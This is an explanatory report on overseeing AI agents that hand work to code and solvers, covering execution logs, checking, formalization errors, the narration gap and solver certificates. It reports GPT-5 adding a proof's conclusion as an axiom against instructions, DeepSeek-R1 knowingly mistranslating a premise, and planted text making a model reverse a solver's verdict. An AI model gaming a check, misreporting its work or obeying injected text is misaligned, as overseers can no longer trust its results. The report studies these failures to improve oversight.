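# Overseeing AI agents that hand computation to external code and solvers

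## Why agents use external computation, and what must then be trusted

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling outside software, known as tools, and reading the results. Agents use many of these tools for computation. They write and run Python programs, query databases, launch physical simulations and call solvers, which are programs that decide or optimise a problem stated in a formal language. A language model can turn a loosely worded question into a program, but it makes mistakes in long exact calculations. A computer running the program does those calculations with little computing power and almost never makes a mistake.

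When an agent hands a calculation to an external program, the answer depends on the program, the data it read, the machine it ran on and the model's account of the output, so an overseer has to check each of these. Any one of them can be wrong while the others are fine, and the overseer usually can't tell from the wording of the final answer.

### What happens in a tool call

*Programmatic tool calling*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a user asks Claude, the company's model, to go through last quarter's customer purchases and name the top five customers by revenue. Claude has no direct access to the sales database. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It writes a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, carries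 out the request and returns a result. The model can then make another call or write its answer.

Here the model writes a short Python script that queries the database, sorts the rows by revenue and prints the first five. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, such a run mainly returns the printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is zero on success. The printed output lists five customers, from C1 at $45,000 down to C3 at $24,000. The model then tells the user that the top five generated $167,500 in total and that C1 generated the most.

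The script printed five separate figures, and the model added them up while writing the reply. The $167,500 total happens to be right, but a reader can't tell from the reply that the model calculated it without code, while the $45,000 came from a database.

Such an exchange can leave both a transcript, which is the text the model read and wrote, and an execution log, which is made by the system that ran the code. Who can keep an execution log depends on where the code runs. Developers run most tools inside their own applications, as Anthropic notes, and can record whatever they like. For some tools, including its code sandbox, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the developer an account of what ran and what it returned.

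### The limits of an unaided model

One argument for external computation comes from Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*. They argue that a language model can get a task right only by accident if the task needs more steps than the model performs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, Sikka and Sikka estimate that a transformer performs roughly N²·d operations, regardless of the subject. On a small Llama model, they found that any 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it contained an equation or a request to explain renewable energy.

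One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, given the distances between them. There are (n−1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. An agent checking a claimed shortest route would have to compare it with all the others. Sikka and Sikka therefore conclude that agents cannot in general verify each other's work on such tasks either.

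The argument is flawed because its bound covers a single pass through the network, while a model that writes out its reasoning makes thousands of passes, each reading everything written so far. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that in a single pass the network behaves like a circuit with a fixed number of parallel stages, and that written intermediate steps (chain of thought) make it strictly more powerful. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These problems include matrix multiplication, another task that Sikka and Sikka claim is impossible.

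Extra steps continue to help as the step budget grows. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that for any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with a budget of r(n)^(1+ε) but not with r(n).

Sikka and Sikka foresaw this reply and gave two reasons for doubting it. Their first reason, that the basic operation of a reasoning model is still the same small pass, fails against the theorems above because many small passes add up to a large computation. Their second reason, that real token budgets are far smaller than hard tasks require, still holds. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice. Sikka and Sikka also cite Apple researchers who found that reasoning models collapse on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Khan,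 Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) dispute that evidence in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blaming artefacts of the experiment and recasting the collapse as an "agentic gap".

The claim about verification is weaker still, because it assumes that a verifier must redo the work. Confirming that a 20-city route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes twenty additions. It is hard to confirm only that no shorter route exists, and Sikka and Sikka reach their enormous count by assuming that the verifier uses no bounds or shortcuts. Matrix multiplication provides a counterexample. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can test a claimed product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector, which takes about n² steps where the usual multiplication takes n³. Each test catches a wrong product with probability at least one half, so twenty tests miss it less than once in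 a million.

### What tools add

The N²·d bound counts operations inside the model, so it does not apply to external software. A script of a few dozen tokens can trigger billions of operations on another machine. Dynamic programming, a textbook method, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop completes in seconds.

Lin and Xu (2025) formalized this as two theorems in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. One concerns a function that assigns every input a fixed but random string of m bits. A model that can call the function always gets the right string, while a model restricted to text can only guess, succeeding with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The proof is sound but narrow, because real functions of this type, such as SHA-256, follow public algorithms that a model could in principle work through in text.

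The other theorem, which matters more in practice, is that for any token budget there is a problem size at which a program fits but the same computation written out step by step does not. For example, a loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as Python and many millions as written-out checks.

They also trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to use Python and compared it with a text-only baseline on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. The tool-using model solved 15.4% of all the problems that the baseline never solved, while the baseline solved 1.8% that the tool-using model never did. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the tool-using model led by about nine percentage points. The baseline seems not to have had the same extra training, so some of the gap may not be due to the tool.

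*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested when models' unaided reasoning fails. Twelve models had to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by reasoning in text and 76–94% when they could call an exact search program. Unaided accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model.

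Their explanation is that the error rate per step rises as the chain gets longer. With the values they fitted for GPT-4o, the chance of m steps without a mistake is at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m+1)),

which drops to one half at about 22 steps. Anyone who wants 95% reliability gets between two and three steps. Encouraging the models to reason at greater length gained about one percentage point, and fine-tuning a small model on ideal solutions gained 0.9.

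The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so the horizon for current systems is probably longer. The search program was flawless, so the gap is an upper bound on the benefit of delegation.

Tools help partly by keeping track of intermediate results. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, however much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal, by contrast, let the precision grow with the length of the text. Fixed-precision transformers can carry out any computation when they run in a loop with an external memory and a few simple tools for reading and updating it. In a test on expressions with 30 operators, this arrangement beat the same models answering in one go by 18 to 35 percentage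 points, even though the tools did no arithmetic and only fetched the next two numbers and stored the result.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching result for a different family of networks. A tool with a fixed, finite memory doesn't change which problems these networks can solve, but an unlimited tape that the network can read and write is enough for full computing power.

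Tools don't always help. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that tool use did not necessarily beat plain written reasoning on prompts with distracting material added. Many of the apparent gains were on problems the model could already solve without tools, and the protocol for calling tools added overhead in every case. The benefit also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles of *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models that could make a move, have a program test the board and then correct themselves gained about 5 to 30 percentage points, with the smallest gains among models that already reasoned well.

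### Where errors go

Even with a flawless search program, the models in the permutation study failed on 6–24% of puzzles. Guo and colleagues trace these failures to bad formatting, misread output and copying errors at the boundary between model and tool. Qiao and colleagues found a similar shift when they tested one model, GLM4.5-air, on 1,300 expressions. Moving from a single answer to the loop with external memory cut its mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but raised protocol failures, such as malformed or truncated output, from 11 to 90. An overseer who checks only the mathematics will miss the errors that delegation introduces.

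It helps to separate six links between a question and its answer. The table shows how each could break in the sales example.

| Link | What it is | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | Turning the question in words into a formal problem for the tool | "Last quarter" becomes a calendar quarter at a company with a different fiscal year |
| Code | The program the agent writes | The script ranks single purchases, so a customer with many small orders drops out |
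| Tool | The outside software that the program calls | The database returns only its first 1,000 rows |
| Environment | The machine, settings and library versions | A time-zone setting moves late orders into the next quarter |
| Run | One particular execution | The query times out, or the agent never runs the script |
| Narration | Turning the output back into an answer | The reply gives a wrong total, or leaves out a warning |

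Each step can fail even when the others work. A perfect database won't correct a misreading of "last quarter", and an exact solver won't correct errors in the formalization of the problem or in the agent's report of the result.

Failures of the run are easy to overlook. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that, with explicit reasoning switched on, worked through a computational problem in text instead of calling the code tool, and gave a confident wrong answer. The same model used the tool correctly with reasoning switched off. In the timeout example in Anthropic's documentation, the database doesn't respond for 270 seconds and the error messages include a timeout, but the return code is zero. A monitor that checks only return codes would count that run as a success.

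Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace a record of the run. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that the text a reasoning model generates does not necessarily reflect what goes on inside it faithfully.

### When results bypass the model

In ordinary tool use, every result enters the model's context, which is the text it reads before writing its next token. The transcript therefore contains everything the tools returned. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the tools. The script pauses at each tool call until the developer's application supplies the result. Only the script's final output enters the model's context, so the transcript may not contain everything the tools returned.

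In the sales example, the script receives the customer rows and the model gets one printed line. Anthropic also describes a check of 20 employees' spending against their budgets. If the model makes each call separately, the check takes 20 round trips and pulls thousands of expense items into the context. A single script does all 20 lookups and prints only the names of those who overspent.

Developers have good reasons to let agents call tools through code. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens and no loss of accuracy, though the method costs slightly more when each turn needs only one or two calls. In a post on connecting agents to tools through code, Anthropic adds that models may make mistakes when they copy large documents between calls, a step that a script avoids. The same post describes a script that reads a 10,000-row spreadsheet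 and shows the model five rows. The harness can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders, so that personal data moves between systems without reaching the model.

When an agent uses external code, the transcript shows an overseer much less than the system processed. Suppose a model writes a script that adds up sales for five regions to find the highest, and the script treats a failed query as an empty list. If the query for the West region fails, the script still finishes normally and prints a plausible answer. Someone reading the transcript can find the line that handles failures but can't tell whether it ran.

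The missing evidence does exist for a while. The developer's application answered each query, so it had the rows and the error and could have saved them. Every request from a script also carries a "caller" field that identifies the code run that issued it, so a developer who stores the requests can match each query to its script. Evidence inside Anthropic's container is easier to lose. According to Anthropic, files that a script writes outside a designated output folder stay in the container, which expires 30 days after it is created.

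### Logging, checking, rerunning and reproducing

Provenance is the record of which inputs, code, settings and decisions produced a result, and logging is how it is collected. For the sales question, a useful log would hold the user's wording, the script, every query with its caller field, the rows returned, the error messages, the library versions, the printed output and the reply. An auditor could use it to establish that the West query failed, but not that the answer is right, because a log records a badly conceived query as accurately as a good one. The log also has to come from the harness or the machine that ran the code, because an agent's own summary of what it ran would itself need checking.

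Logs often store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If the sales table has the same hash in March as in January, it has not changed, though it may have been wrong in January. A hash can also change when the visible content stays the same. For example, Anthropic embeds a signed credential in images, audio and video when a developer downloads them, so a downloaded chart has a different hash from the copy in the container even though the picture is identical.

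Checking means testing an answer against a specification, the exact statement of what the program or proof must establish. Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. To check the top five, a program adds up each customer's purchases and confirms that nobody outside the list exceeds C3's $24,000. Some tools also produce a certificate, which is extra output that a simple program called a checker can use to confirm the answer without repeating the search. For example, a 950-kilometre route through all the cities is a certificate for the claim that a tour of under 1,000 kilometres exists.

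A check's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its result to be reliable. For the sales check, that includes the checker, the software that runs it, the database rows and the specification. Most of the skill in designing a check lies in shrinking the trusted base, but the base always includes the specification. If "revenue" should have excluded refunds and the specification doesn't mention them, the check passes even though the answer is wrong.

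A rerun executes the same code on the same inputs in the same environment. A matching result rules out a one-off glitch and an invented number, and shows that the log is complete enough to work from. But a rerun repeats every mistake in the script, so a match doesn't show that the script is correct. Reruns also take preparation. The live database will have changed by the time an auditor reruns the code, so someone must have saved the rows that the original run used. Anthropic's page specifies Python 3.11 on Linux with one processor and 5 GiB of memory, but it lists the installed libraries without version numbers, so the version numbers have to come from the log.

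Independent reproduction means getting the same result with separately written code or a different tool. If an analyst who has not seen the script writes their own database query and gets the same five customers, a bug in the script is unlikely to explain the answer. The analyst and the agent can still reach the same wrong answer if both wrongly assumed a calendar quarter, or if both read a table that was missing the West region. Agreement between two runs of the same language model is weaker evidence than agreement between the agent and the analyst, because a model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again.

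## Asking a logic or optimisation solver a question in words

When an agent uses a solver to answer someone's question, the answer depends on how the agent translates the question into formal terms and reports the result, as well as on the solver. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, model this as a loop in which the language model formalizes the question, the solver decides the formal problem, and the language model narrates the result to the user. Their model covers yes-or-no questions put to a solver for logical formulas, which answers "satisfiable" if some choice of values makes the formula true and "unsatisfiable" if none does. Optimisation problems go through the same three steps.

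### What each step has to get right

Call the formula that the model wrote φ, and the formula that captures what the user meant φ\*. D(φ) is the correct verdict on φ, and v is the verdict that the solver actually returned. A fixed rule ρ turns a verdict into an answer to the user's question. Huang and Deng then define faithfulness separately for each step:

- Formalization is faithful if D(φ) = D(φ\*), so that the model's formula has the same correct verdict as the intended one.
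- The verdict is faithful if v = D(φ).
- Narration is faithful if the conclusion stated in the reply equals ρ(v).

If all three hold and ρ is the right rule, the user gets the right answer.

A certificate for a solver's answer shows only that the verdict is correct for the formula the solver was given. The program that checks the certificate takes the formula, the verdict and the certificate as inputs, but not the user's question or the model's final reply. It therefore can't detect a formula that mistranslates the question or a reply that misreports the verdict. For the same reason, a proof checker accepts a correct proof of a misstated theorem.

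### A bakery and three wrong models

Suppose a bakery earns $3 on each cake and $2 on each loaf. Its oven holds four items, it has tins for three cakes, and a contract obliges it to bake at least as many loaves as cakes. The owner asks an agent how to fill the oven. With x cakes and y loaves, neither of them negative, the formal problem is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, y ≥ x.

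A full oven earns $8 plus $1 for every cake, and the contract allows at most two cakes among four items. The best plan is therefore two cakes and two loaves, which earns $10.

If the agent leaves out y ≥ x, the solver returns three cakes and one loaf for $11. That answer is correct for the problem the solver received, and a certificate for it would be valid. Anyone can spot the mistake without knowing the right answer by comparing the plan with the owner's original words, because one loaf is fewer than three cakes.

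If the agent instead adds a limit of one cake, the solver returns one cake and three loaves for $9. This plan obeys every rule the owner gave, so it passes the same test, although the bakery could earn a dollar more. A better plan that the owner's rules allow, such as two cakes and two loaves, would show that the model is wrong, but the solver will never return such a plan because the model forbids it.

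An agent can also get the right answer from a wrong model. If it writes "at most two cakes" in place of the contract rule, the solver still returns two cakes and two loaves, earning $10. Huang and Deng's definition would count this model as faithful for the question of whether the bakery can earn more than $10, because it gives the same verdict as the correct model. But if the bakery buys an oven that holds six, the correct model gives three of each, earning $15, while the wrong one gives two cakes and four loaves, earning $14. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which two models agree only if they allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. Anyone who will reuse a model with new numbers needs this stricter standard.

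### How often the translation goes wrong

The best recent evidence on optimisation comes from *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries. Eleven models released in 2026 received the clients' original material and could question a simulated client about the business at any stage. A hidden program then tested each plan against every constraint and compared its value with that of the solution human experts had delivered.

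The plans satisfied all the constraints in 45% to 88% of runs, depending on the model. Those that did had an average value between 97% and 101% of the experts'. The agents produced far more plans like the bakery's $11 one, which breaks a rule, than like its $9 one, which obeys the rules but earns too little. For the best model, infeasible plans accounted for about 86% of the shortfall against the experts. Some of these failures were ordinary programming faults, but such faults were the largest category of error for only two of the eleven models. The others more often got a constraint, an objective or some other part of the formulation wrong.

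The agents also asked most of their questions too early to learn from their mistakes. They asked between 87% and 98% of their questions to the client before writing any solver code. Later questions led to a confirmed fix more often. For one model, 71% of the questions it asked when it had a complete plan but had not yet passed its own checks led to a confirmed fix. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of asking late, because Wang and colleagues counted routine early requests for information as resolving nothing.

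Smaller studies found the errors in the same place. *SemOPT* (2026) sorted the 40 errors that remained after an automated search for better formulations, and found 28 in the mathematical model, nine in the choice of modelling strategy and three in the solver code. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), the share of models with exactly the right optimal value was consistently lower than the share that compiled. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, attributes 21–31% of failures purely to coding errors, so feeding error messages back to the language model can't help with most failures. The survey's most extreme example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model. On problems that combine several requirements, 91.1% of its programs gave the solver a solvable problem, but only 0.5% represented the intended problem correctly.

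### Do models bend the problem to fit the proof?

A model that writes both the formal problem and the proof could adjust the problem until the proof succeeds. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then prove the conclusion or its negation.

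When models wrote the axioms and proof in one go, 87–99% of their files compiled. To test for cheating, Kim and colleagues ran each problem twice, telling the model once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. Faithful axioms from consistent premises can't support both proofs. On the larger of the two datasets, with 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for at most four problems per condition after the researchers removed faulty problems. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and the researchers found no systematic gaming.

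The results changed when they had the model fix its axioms first and then prove the conclusion from them in a separate step. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite explicit instructions not to, and more than half the time the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed axioms, but some of them were already wrong.

One problem shows the difference. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Getting from one to the other requires a rule about where the games took place. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that reading the premise as the conclusion would make the theorem trivial, then translated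 it that way.

A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof step, if the harness saved both versions. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation leaves nothing to compare, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it. Their finding of no systematic gaming therefore holds only for the kinds of unfaithfulness their methods could detect.

### Training a model to use a solver

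In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to use Z3, a solver for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and other kinds of data. The agent can either run a complete program in Z3's input language or finish with an answer. After each run, it receives the verdict or the error message and can revise its program.

To show that a claim follows from some premises, the agent should first use Z3 to check that the premises are consistent. It should then add the negation of the claim and check again. If Z3 now returns "unsatisfiable", the premises can't all be true while the claim is false, so the claim follows. Without the first check, contradictory premises would appear to prove any claim, because they are unsatisfiable whatever the agent adds to them.

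For training data, Ganguly and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempt several thousand problems and sorted its attempts into tiers. A Gold attempt had the right answer and a working, non-trivial program that used the content of the problem and got a real verdict from Z3. A Silver attempt had the right answer with weaker formal support, and the rest were Rejected. The smaller models first learned to imitate the 10,785 Gold attempts, and then to prefer them over Silver and Rejected ones.

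On 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%, and its solver calls per attempt fell from 4.1 to 2.5. The largest model started at 99.1%, so it had little room to improve.

These large improvements in reliability are in final answers. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice or general-knowledge tests, on which a model can produce the right answer and attach a formula that has little to do with it. The filter that checks whether a program uses the content of the problem works by matching text strings. After the imitation stage, dropping this filter and the one for trivial programs changed the share of problems solved on all four attempts only from 40.9% to 40.3% on five hard benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check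 can certify that a formalization preserves meaning.

### Checking the formalization

An overseer can still catch many bad translations. The table applies the main checks to the bakery.

| Check | Contract rule missing ($11) | One-cake limit added ($9) | An error that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the returned plan against the original words | Catches it | Misses it | Any added restriction |
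| Test instances with known answers | Catches it | Catches it | "At most two cakes" in place of the contract rule, if every test has a four-item oven |
| Back-translation into English | Catches it if the reader notices the absence | Catches it if the reader notices the addition | A difference that the English wording blurs |
| Two independent formalizations | Catches it, with three cakes and one loaf as the counterexample | Catches it, with two of each as the counterexample | A misreading that both share |
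| Human review | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | A rule that the client never mentioned |

Test instances need someone to work out the answers beforehand, which is easy for a problem about a four-item oven but hard for one about an airline. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, avoid this by changing a number in the problem and checking how the optimum changes. For example, a bigger oven must never lower the profit. They prove that a correct model always passes their tests as long as the tests describe the role of each number correctly. In experiments on 326 reference models, the tests raised no false alarms. An earlier method, which flags a model when its optimum barely changes, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them.

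The tests caught 56.1% of the core errors that Li and Hai planted. They also caught 40.4% of the wrong models whose optimal value happened to be right, which comparing answers can't catch. A full set took about 25 solver calls and a hundredth of a second per model, so there is little reason to skip it. But the $11 and $9 models would both pass, because the contract rule contains no number to change and the profit under a one-cake limit never moves in a forbidden direction.

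Li and Hai also show that tests of this kind can't detect a missing constraint if it would make no difference on the instances tested. In the bakery example, the contract already limits the number of cakes to two when the oven holds four items, so an agent could leave out the tin limit and pass every test at that size. With a ten-item oven, its model's solution would be five cakes, but the bakery has only three tins.

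*VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to turn a proposed model into small questions that a language model can answer by itself. One such question would be whether the owner's words allow three cakes and one loaf.

Back-translation works better when the translator hasn't seen the original request. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model described a formal specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compared that description with the requirement. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some faithful and some defective. The score was the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of defective pairs caught. The method scored 88–93%, depending on the formal language, while a single model that saw both sides at once scored 80–84%. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the score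 by up to three points, presumably because the translator then tended to describe what it expected to find.

All 182 defective examples in the benchmark's program-contract section still passed formal verification. The method let through about 12% of the defective Lean statements. Its advantage over a single well-briefed model nearly vanished when Amster and colleagues used the strongest judge they tried and gave it the formal text as well. Most of the defects came from mechanical edits, such as negating a statement, which may be easier to spot than an agent's own misunderstandings.

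Some systems add a third translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalize 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translate the results back into English, and formalize that English again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. They were for 45–67% of rules at first, and for 79–86% after a repair procedure in which each model diagnosed its own errors.

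Agreement was some evidence that a rule had kept its meaning, but far from proof. A separate language classifier, which is unreliable on legal text, flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. In the bakery, for example, if the first formalization omits the contract rule, the English version omits it too, and so does the second formalization, which the model writes from that English. The two formalizations then match despite the omission. A round trip is therefore a weaker check than comparing two formalizations that are each written from the owner's own words.

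A solver can compare two such formalizations exactly. Zhang and colleagues have it search for a plan that the first allows and the second forbids, then for the reverse, and finally for two plans that the formalizations rank differently. If all three searches return "unsatisfiable", the formalizations are equivalent. If any search succeeds, the solver returns a concrete example that a person can judge. With a ten-second limit, this comparison settled 94.6% of 3,034 textbook and industrial problems.

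Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a written mathematical model and code that a language model produced together, so the two were hardly independent. After automatic repair, they matched in 88.2% of cases, but they both matched and had the right answer in only 40.2%. In 48% of cases, then, they matched but the answer was wrong, which shows how often matching formalizations can be wrong together. The language models were small and old, so current ones would do better on both measures.

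Huang and Deng recommend that human reviewers spend their time on the formalization, since rereading a checked verdict adds nothing. Checking the formalization takes a minute for a bakery, but Amrollahi and colleagues needed close to 200 predicates for Texas law, and they consider it impractical to check such formalizations by hand at scale. A reviewer's time is probably better spent on a blind back-translation and a few borderline plans than on the formulas. The reviewer also has to know the business, because nobody can spot a missing rule by reading a brief that never contained it.

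### The narration gap

Suppose the formalization is right and the owner asks whether $10 is the most the bakery can earn. The agent asks the solver for a plan that obeys all the rules and earns more than $10. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such plan exists, so the answer to the owner is yes. The agent could easily write "The solver returned unsatisfiable, so no" instead, which reports the solver's result correctly but gives the owner the wrong answer.

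Huang and Deng call this weak point the narration gap and compare three monitors for it. The first compares the verdict quoted in the reply with the solver's actual verdict. It passes the sentence above because both are "unsatisfiable". The second checks that the reply is consistent with itself, so it passes a reply that misquotes the verdict as "satisfiable" and then reasons correctly from that to "no". The third compares the reply's final conclusion with the answer implied by the solver's actual verdict. Only this monitor catches every reversal without false alarms, and Huang and Deng prove that any monitor without access to both the conclusion and the actual verdict will miss some reversals. An auditor who wants to run the third comparison later needs the verdict from the execution log.

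To make the comparison, the monitor has to compute ρ(v), the answer that the verdict implies, so the system can just print that answer. Huang and Deng recommend this approach, in which a few lines of fixed code translate "unsatisfiable" into "yes, $10 is the most you can earn" and the language model has no part in the conclusion. It also avoids the awkward step of extracting a conclusion from free prose before checking it.

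Without interference, four of the five open models tested (8 to 20 billion parameters) never reversed a verified verdict, and the fifth did so in 4 of 240 cases. However, text planted in the material that the narrating model reads can make it state the opposite of the verdict. Warning the model about such text reduces these reversals but does not eliminate them.

Fixed code can state only what follows mechanically from the solver's output. It can print the number of cakes, the number of loaves and the profit, but if the owner asks whether to renegotiate the contract, a language model will write the advice, which again may not follow from the solver's output. The rule ρ also becomes part of the trusted base. A programmer who forgets that "unsatisfiable" means "yes" here will reverse every answer, though a couple of test questions would reveal the mistake. And if the agent left out the contract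 rule, the code will still print three cakes, one loaf and $11, an answer that ignores the contract.

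## Checking a solver that answers "impossible" or "optimal"

Anyone can check whether the bakery's $10 plan, two cakes and two loaves, follows the owner's rules. But when a solver reports that no plan earns more, it returns only the word "unsatisfiable", without a plan that anyone could check.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) solves a problem with the same asymmetry. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible for n = 7,824, and a computer can check a proposed split in a second, but it is impossible for n = 7,825, so there is no split to check.

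A solver answers "impossible" after ruling out large parts of the search at once. If a bug makes it rule out a part that contains a solution, the wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. The code is too long for anyone to exclude such bugs by reading it. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counted 519,367 lines in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, two widely used solvers.

Negative answers often matter most in security work because they include claims such as "no attack path exists". In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for such answers at secunet, a German security company. The system accepts "impossible" or "optimal" only if the solver supplies a certificate and a checker that has itself been proved correct accepts that certificate.

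### A proof in two lines

The simplest certificates come from SAT solvers, which work on variables that are either true or false. Their input is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Philipp's example has four clauses about two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four ways to set x and y violates one clause, so no solution exists. With hundreds of variables, there are too many settings to check one by one, so the solver writes a proof. The proof adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which can never hold because it has no alternatives. In the LRAT format, the proof for this example has two lines.

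| Line in the file | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| `5 1 0 1 2 0` | Clause 5: x | Clauses 1 and 2 |
| `6 0 5 3 4 0` | Clause 6: the empty clause | Clauses 5, 3 and 4 |

Each line lists, in order, the number of the new clause, the clause's alternatives (1 stands for x), a zero, the hints and another zero.

To check clause 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. Clause 2 requires x to be true or y to be false, and neither holds. This is a contradiction, so x must be true.

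The empty clause has no alternatives to negate, so the checker begins line 6 without an assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true. But clause 4 requires at least one of them to be false, so the original four clauses cannot all be true.

The hints list the clauses that the checker needs, in the order it needs them. A line in the older DRAT format contains only the new clause, so the checker has to find the others. Checking a single line can require thousands of forced values, and the checker has to search for the clause that forces each one. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT because this search took the most time in checking.

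The checker doesn't have to trust the hints, because a bad hint can cause it to reject a correct proof but not to accept a false one. Suppose line 5 cited clauses 1 and 3. When the checker assumes that x is false, clause 1 still forces y to be true, but clause 3 then holds, so the checker finds no contradiction and rejects the line.

Because the checker doesn't search, it is simple enough for people or agents to prove it correct. Philipp's formal specification of LRAT checking is 26 lines long. LRAT also allows some steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses but never remove the last solution. Solvers use these steps, for example, to handle mirror-image cases only once.

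### A 200-terabyte proof

SAT solvers adopted DRAT because it is easy for them to write. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues kept the solvers unchanged and used an unverified program to add the hints to the DRAT proof. A checker that had itself been proved correct then tested the result, so neither the solver nor that program had to be correct.

The proof that 7,825 is impossible shows how large certificates can get. Heule and colleagues solved the problem in about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed 68-gigabyte file that anyone could use to rebuild the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second run with hints and a formally verified checker. The hinted proof took up 389 terabytes, and checking it took 2,608 processor-days, more than solving the problem had taken.

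Such evidence is easily lost. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the 68-gigabyte file no longer worked in August 2026. Szeider's tool avoids storing the certificate by checking each part while the solver is still running, and it processed 174 terabytes for another problem this way. A later auditor therefore has no certificate to recheck and must run the solver again.

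### How "optimal" becomes "impossible"

An "optimal" answer consists of a solution, which anyone can test, and a claim that no better one exists. The bakery's profits are whole dollars, so in that example the claim is that no plan earns $11 or more.

Two numbers are enough to prove it. Take five times the oven rule, x + y ≤ 4, and add the contract rule once, written as x − y ≤ 0. The sum is

6x + 4y ≤ 20, and therefore 3x + 2y ≤ 10.

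The left side is the profit, so no plan earns more than $10. The solver may have searched for a long time to find the multipliers 5 and 1, but a checker only has to multiply and add. Harder problems need longer certificates. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a method that adds a rule after each solution, requiring the next one to be better. When the rules contradict each other, the last solution found is optimal.

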